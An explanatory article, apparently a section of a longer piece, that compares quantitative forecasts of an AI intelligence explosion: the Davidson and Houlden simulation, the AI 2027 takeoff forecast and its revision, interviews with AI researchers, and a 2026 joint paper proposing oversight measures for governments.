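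Better evidence may come from Anthropic soon. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model design. If those categories don't cover growth in research compute and efficiency, METR could repeat its assessment in 2027 and let other researchers check the result.

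## Combining the assumptions into an estimate

If each of the seven assumptions behind a full runaway had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all seven held would be 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even if every assumption in it is likely. But these assumptions aren't independent, so 21 per cent could be much too low or somewhat too high.

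### What goes wrong when people multiply

Suppose there is an even chance that AI develops excellent research judgement. If it does, each assumption has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 65 per cent chance. (Research judgement wouldn't really affect all seven equally, but treating it that way simplifies the calculation.) Each assumption still has an 80 per cent chance overall. The chance that all seven hold is 70 per cent if AI develops excellent research judgement and 5 per cent if it doesn't, which averages out at 37 per cent.

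A forecaster can reach 37 per cent by estimating the probability of each assumption, given that all the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the results. In this example, these probabilities are 80, 83, 85, 88, 90, 91 and 92 per cent. They rise because each assumption that holds makes it more likely that AI has research judgement.

Dependence between the assumptions can also lower their combined probability. If companies build factories and power stations everywhere to avoid a chip shortage, they make it more likely that no input limits research but less likely that ecosystems survive unharmed.

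The estimate also depends on how many assumptions somebody divides the scenario into. Fourteen independent assumptions at 80 per cent each give 4 per cent, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding steps. Some claims may also not need every assumption. For example, a forecast only that AI will become vastly superhuman can omit the assumptions about solved tasks, ecosystems and shorter cycles. The other four assumptions, at 80 per cent each, give 41 per cent if they are independent.

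Treating overlapping routes as independent can cause the opposite mistake. Forethought's rough chances that progress accelerates were 50 per cent with software alone, 75 per cent with better chips as well, and 90 per cent with more chips too. If these were three independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 99 per cent. But the later figures already include the earlier routes, so the combined chance is 90 per cent.

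### A model of a short burst

A simulation can handle some of these problems, because it draws many combinations of inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. The most detailed public example for a short burst of AI progress is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. Its simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher and each system thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The stock of chips stays fixed.

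Three inputs matter most:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a middle value of 8.
- **The return to research.** This ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, just above the threshold for acceleration.
- **The room left for improvement.** Software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches a ceiling.

The estimate of the initial speed-up relies heavily on a few researchers' guesses. Five of them, asked directly, gave answers implying that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, but their separate guesses about each source of improvement implied 28 times. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI may already have made the easy improvements.

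The middle value for the return, 1.2, comes from adjusting the estimate for image recognition, 1.4. Doubling that estimate to allow for more capable models gives 2.8, and adding improvements made after the main training run gives about 4. Allowing for a fixed supply of chips lowers the return to 3 and then 1.7, and allowing for harder discoveries by 2030 lowers it to 1.2. The doubling is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would give a final return of about 1.0, at the threshold for acceleration, while using 2.5 would give about 1.5, well above it.

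The room for improvement is even more speculative. By one rough estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore reduce the calculations needed by about four factors of ten, or two to six allowing for error. They add another four to ten for learning more efficiently than people do, for example through better teaching material and a learning algorithm free of the brain's physical constraints.

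In the simulation, software first doubles in three months divided by the initial speed-up. The time for each later doubling follows from:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to research, and p measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work in parallel. With each doubling, r falls by the same amount, and it reaches zero at the ceiling.

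In about 60 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happens within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years of progress does. Software accounted for only half of recent progress, so without new chips it would have to improve six times as fast to produce three years of progress in one.

### Which input moves the result most

With every input at its middle value, the same equations give about 4.4 years of progress in the fastest twelve months. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

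| Input | Range | Years of progress at the low end | Years of progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Room for improvement | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Gain from parallel work (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The return to research has the largest effect on the estimate. If the return is 3.6, software reaches the limit of its possible improvement in about eight months. If it is 0.4, progress slows so quickly that the year brings no more than a normal year would, though without any new chips.

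The 60 per cent figure depends almost as much on the initial speed-up. If the pace of progress stayed constant after the first jump, any speed-up above 6 would produce three years of progress in one. On the model's logarithmic scale, 60 per cent of the range from 2 to 32 lies above 6. A reader who thinks a fixed supply of chips would limit the jump to threefold should therefore expect a much lower figure, even if the return to research is fairly good.

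Ten years of progress in one year is harder to get, because even the highest initial speed-up isn't enough with the other inputs at their middle values. It also requires a high return and a distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. This follows from their inputs, which allow at most 16 years of progress.

Critics dispute the model's inputs and structure. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress, which is close to the low end of the range in the table's first row. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, and a lower value would make the high results much less likely.

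Another criticism is that the simulation starts with a sudden jump, although AI will probably take over research gradually. Davidson and Houlden tested a gradual version and say their broad conclusion still holds. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changes, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 17 to 32 per cent. They attribute the rise to that version's higher return and greater room for improvement. An estimate that nearly doubles after a reasonable change of assumptions should not be treated as a precise probability, and Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the specific numbers.

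### The AI 2027 forecast of vastly superhuman AI

The AI 2027 group's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long AI would take to become vastly superhuman. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow. A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and more cheaply. For each later step, the paper estimates how long people alone would need and how much AI would speed up the work.

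| Step | Time with human researchers alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human AI researcher | 4 years (with a 15 per cent chance of no time at all) | 5-fold to 25-fold | about 4 months |
| From there to an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25-fold to 250-fold | about 4 months |
| From there to AI vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250-fold to 2,000-fold | about 2 months |

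The three median forecasts add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole process is about thirteen, because each step has a small chance of taking decades and a long delay at any step holds up the later ones. The median date for completing the last step is April 2028, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to after 2100.

The estimate of 19 years for the next step comes from assuming that research reaches the level of a median AI researcher after 10 years' work and the level of the best after another 5. If going from the median to the best took 10 years instead, the same formula would give 60 years. These inputs are guesses, and small disagreements about early progress lead to very large disagreements about later progress.

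Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates also show how multiplying guesses can go wrong. They estimated separately how much AI would help by choosing, designing and shrinking experiments, and the factors multiplied to a speed-up of 417. A method that started from a survey about the overall effect gave 24, and multiplying a few broader estimates, for faster work, more workers, better researchers and less variety among them, gave 26. They thought 417 was too high and used 25. The improvements behind the 417 probably overlap, since a researcher who has already cut an experiment short can't save the same time again by making it smaller.

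The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives only a 38 per cent chance that the step from superhuman coder to vastly superhuman AI is as quick as the earlier median. The main change is in how fast AI's research judgement, or "taste", improves. In the old model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 30 per cent less time than the last. In the new one, each takes 20 per cent longer in the middle case, if better judgement is the only source of improvement and no compute is added. The doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, a separate result that happens to match the 38 per cent chance above.

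The new model also shows why forecasters can't treat the assumptions as independent. In 17 per cent of all simulations, the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. That rises to 35 per cent among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The modellers deliberately linked how quickly coding and research judgement improve, so an early arrival makes a fast explosion more likely.

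Eli Lifland adjusts the model's output for things it omits, such as automated chip production. He gives a 30 per cent chance that AI becomes vastly superhuman within a year of being able to do all of a company's coding, and 60 per cent within three years. His unadjusted figures were 26 and 43 per cent.

### Where the slower forecasts differ

Forecasters from FutureSearch, whose estimates appear beside Kokotajlo and Lifland's, expected both early steps to take longer. Their median was about seven months for the first step and a year for the second, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's four months for each. They estimated that the second step would need less human research, 11.5 years instead of 19, so they apparently expected AI to speed up the work much less. Only three or four FutureSearch forecasters took part.

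A 2023 survey of AI academics gave far later dates. The median was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation. Machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording of the questions. As AI Futures Project points out, most of these experts may not have thought much about forecasting AI. The survey is also three years old, and it asked for dates rather than the assumptions behind them, so nobody can tell exactly why respondents expected slower progress.

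The group's own revision is easier to take apart. With middle values for all inputs, the superhuman coder arrived up to five years later in the new model than in the old one:

- About two years came from a smaller boost from AI before that point, partly because the old model had ignored the rising difficulty of software research.
- About one year came from including the compute that experiments need.
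- About one year came from slower growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from other changes, mostly to estimates of how quickly AI takes on longer tasks.

At least three of the five years therefore depend on whether each gain is large enough to produce the next and whether another input limits research. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later moved the group's dates slightly earlier, but those dates are for the start of the process, not its speed afterwards.

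### What 25 researchers expected

Interviews can help explain such disagreements even when they don't produce probabilities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The questions covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release the resulting models, and what risks and rules would follow.

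Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first becomes a better coding assistant and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having or judging research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having or judging ideas to be harder for AI.

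Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers can watch progress directly in unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in that progress, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics have less access, and one PhD student said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split is therefore weak evidence about who is right.

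Twenty of the 25 participants in a study by Field and colleagues considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share probably overstates concern among AI researchers generally, because the study found many of its 182 invitees through papers and workshops on self-improvement or through personal contacts. It also defined automated research loosely, as AI that contributes meaningfully to building leading models, so someone could expect it without expecting runaway self-improvement.

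The interviewees disagreed about fixed limits, or "red lines", that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Some thought such limits would be hard to define or enforce. Almost all favoured more openness, which matters because many expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. In their summary, Field and colleagues report that 17 of 25 expected this, but in their results they report that half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer did.

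### The joint paper of September 2026

A more prominent assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. This definition describes a burst of progress, though they think such a burst could lead to superhuman AI.

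They consider full automation of AI research within a few years a serious possibility. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models, they estimate that OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They also calculate that AI progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

The second calculation assumes a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from three areas of AI research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. But a λ above 1 is hard to reconcile with duplicated work. Halving both numbers leaves the return to research at about 1.4, but progress then takes about 32 months, instead of 17, to become ten times as fast. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any initial jump from automation, which could make the date much earlier.

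Chan and colleagues' 90 per cent range for the return extends below 1 in two of the three research areas. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They also say they lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They give no overall probability. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but their paper says only that such models could.

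The proposals for governments have three parts. The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, through standard reports on automated research and possibly independent auditors on site. The second is to develop ways to slow or direct an intelligence explosion, such as limits on how much capability may rise in a given period and procedures for pausing work in data centres. The third is to prepare for the effects with emergency plans, stronger checks on power and better defences against misuse. The case for these measures doesn't depend on an explosion being likely, since laws and inspection systems could take longer to set up than the explosion would take to happen.

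### Which claim each estimate supports

| Estimate | Claim | Result | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Short burst | About 60 per cent for three or more years of progress in one, and 20 per cent for ten or more | AI does all AI research; no new chips |
| Chan and colleagues | Short burst | Possible; no probability | AI does most or all AI research |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Vastly superhuman AI | Median of about 13 months | Superhuman coder in March 2027; no growth in training compute |
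| Lifland's adjusted forecast | Vastly superhuman AI | 30 per cent within one year, 60 per cent within three | AI does all of a company's coding |

Each probability in the table applies only once AI has reached the stated starting point. Someone who gives AI a 50 per cent chance of doing all AI research by 2030 would multiply that by the 60 per cent chance of a burst, which gives a 30 per cent chance of a burst that starts by then. To estimate the chance that this leads to vastly superhuman AI, they would also need the chance that the burst continues far enough and extends beyond AI research. Davidson and Houlden don't estimate this, because their model measures only how useful AI is for AI research.

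Averaging the four estimates would count some of the evidence more than once. Davidson helped write both the joint paper and the burst model, which rely on similar historical estimates of the return to research. The burst model and the AI 2027 forecast also appear to use the same survey of five researchers, and Davidson and Houlden take several of their speed-up figures from AI 2027.
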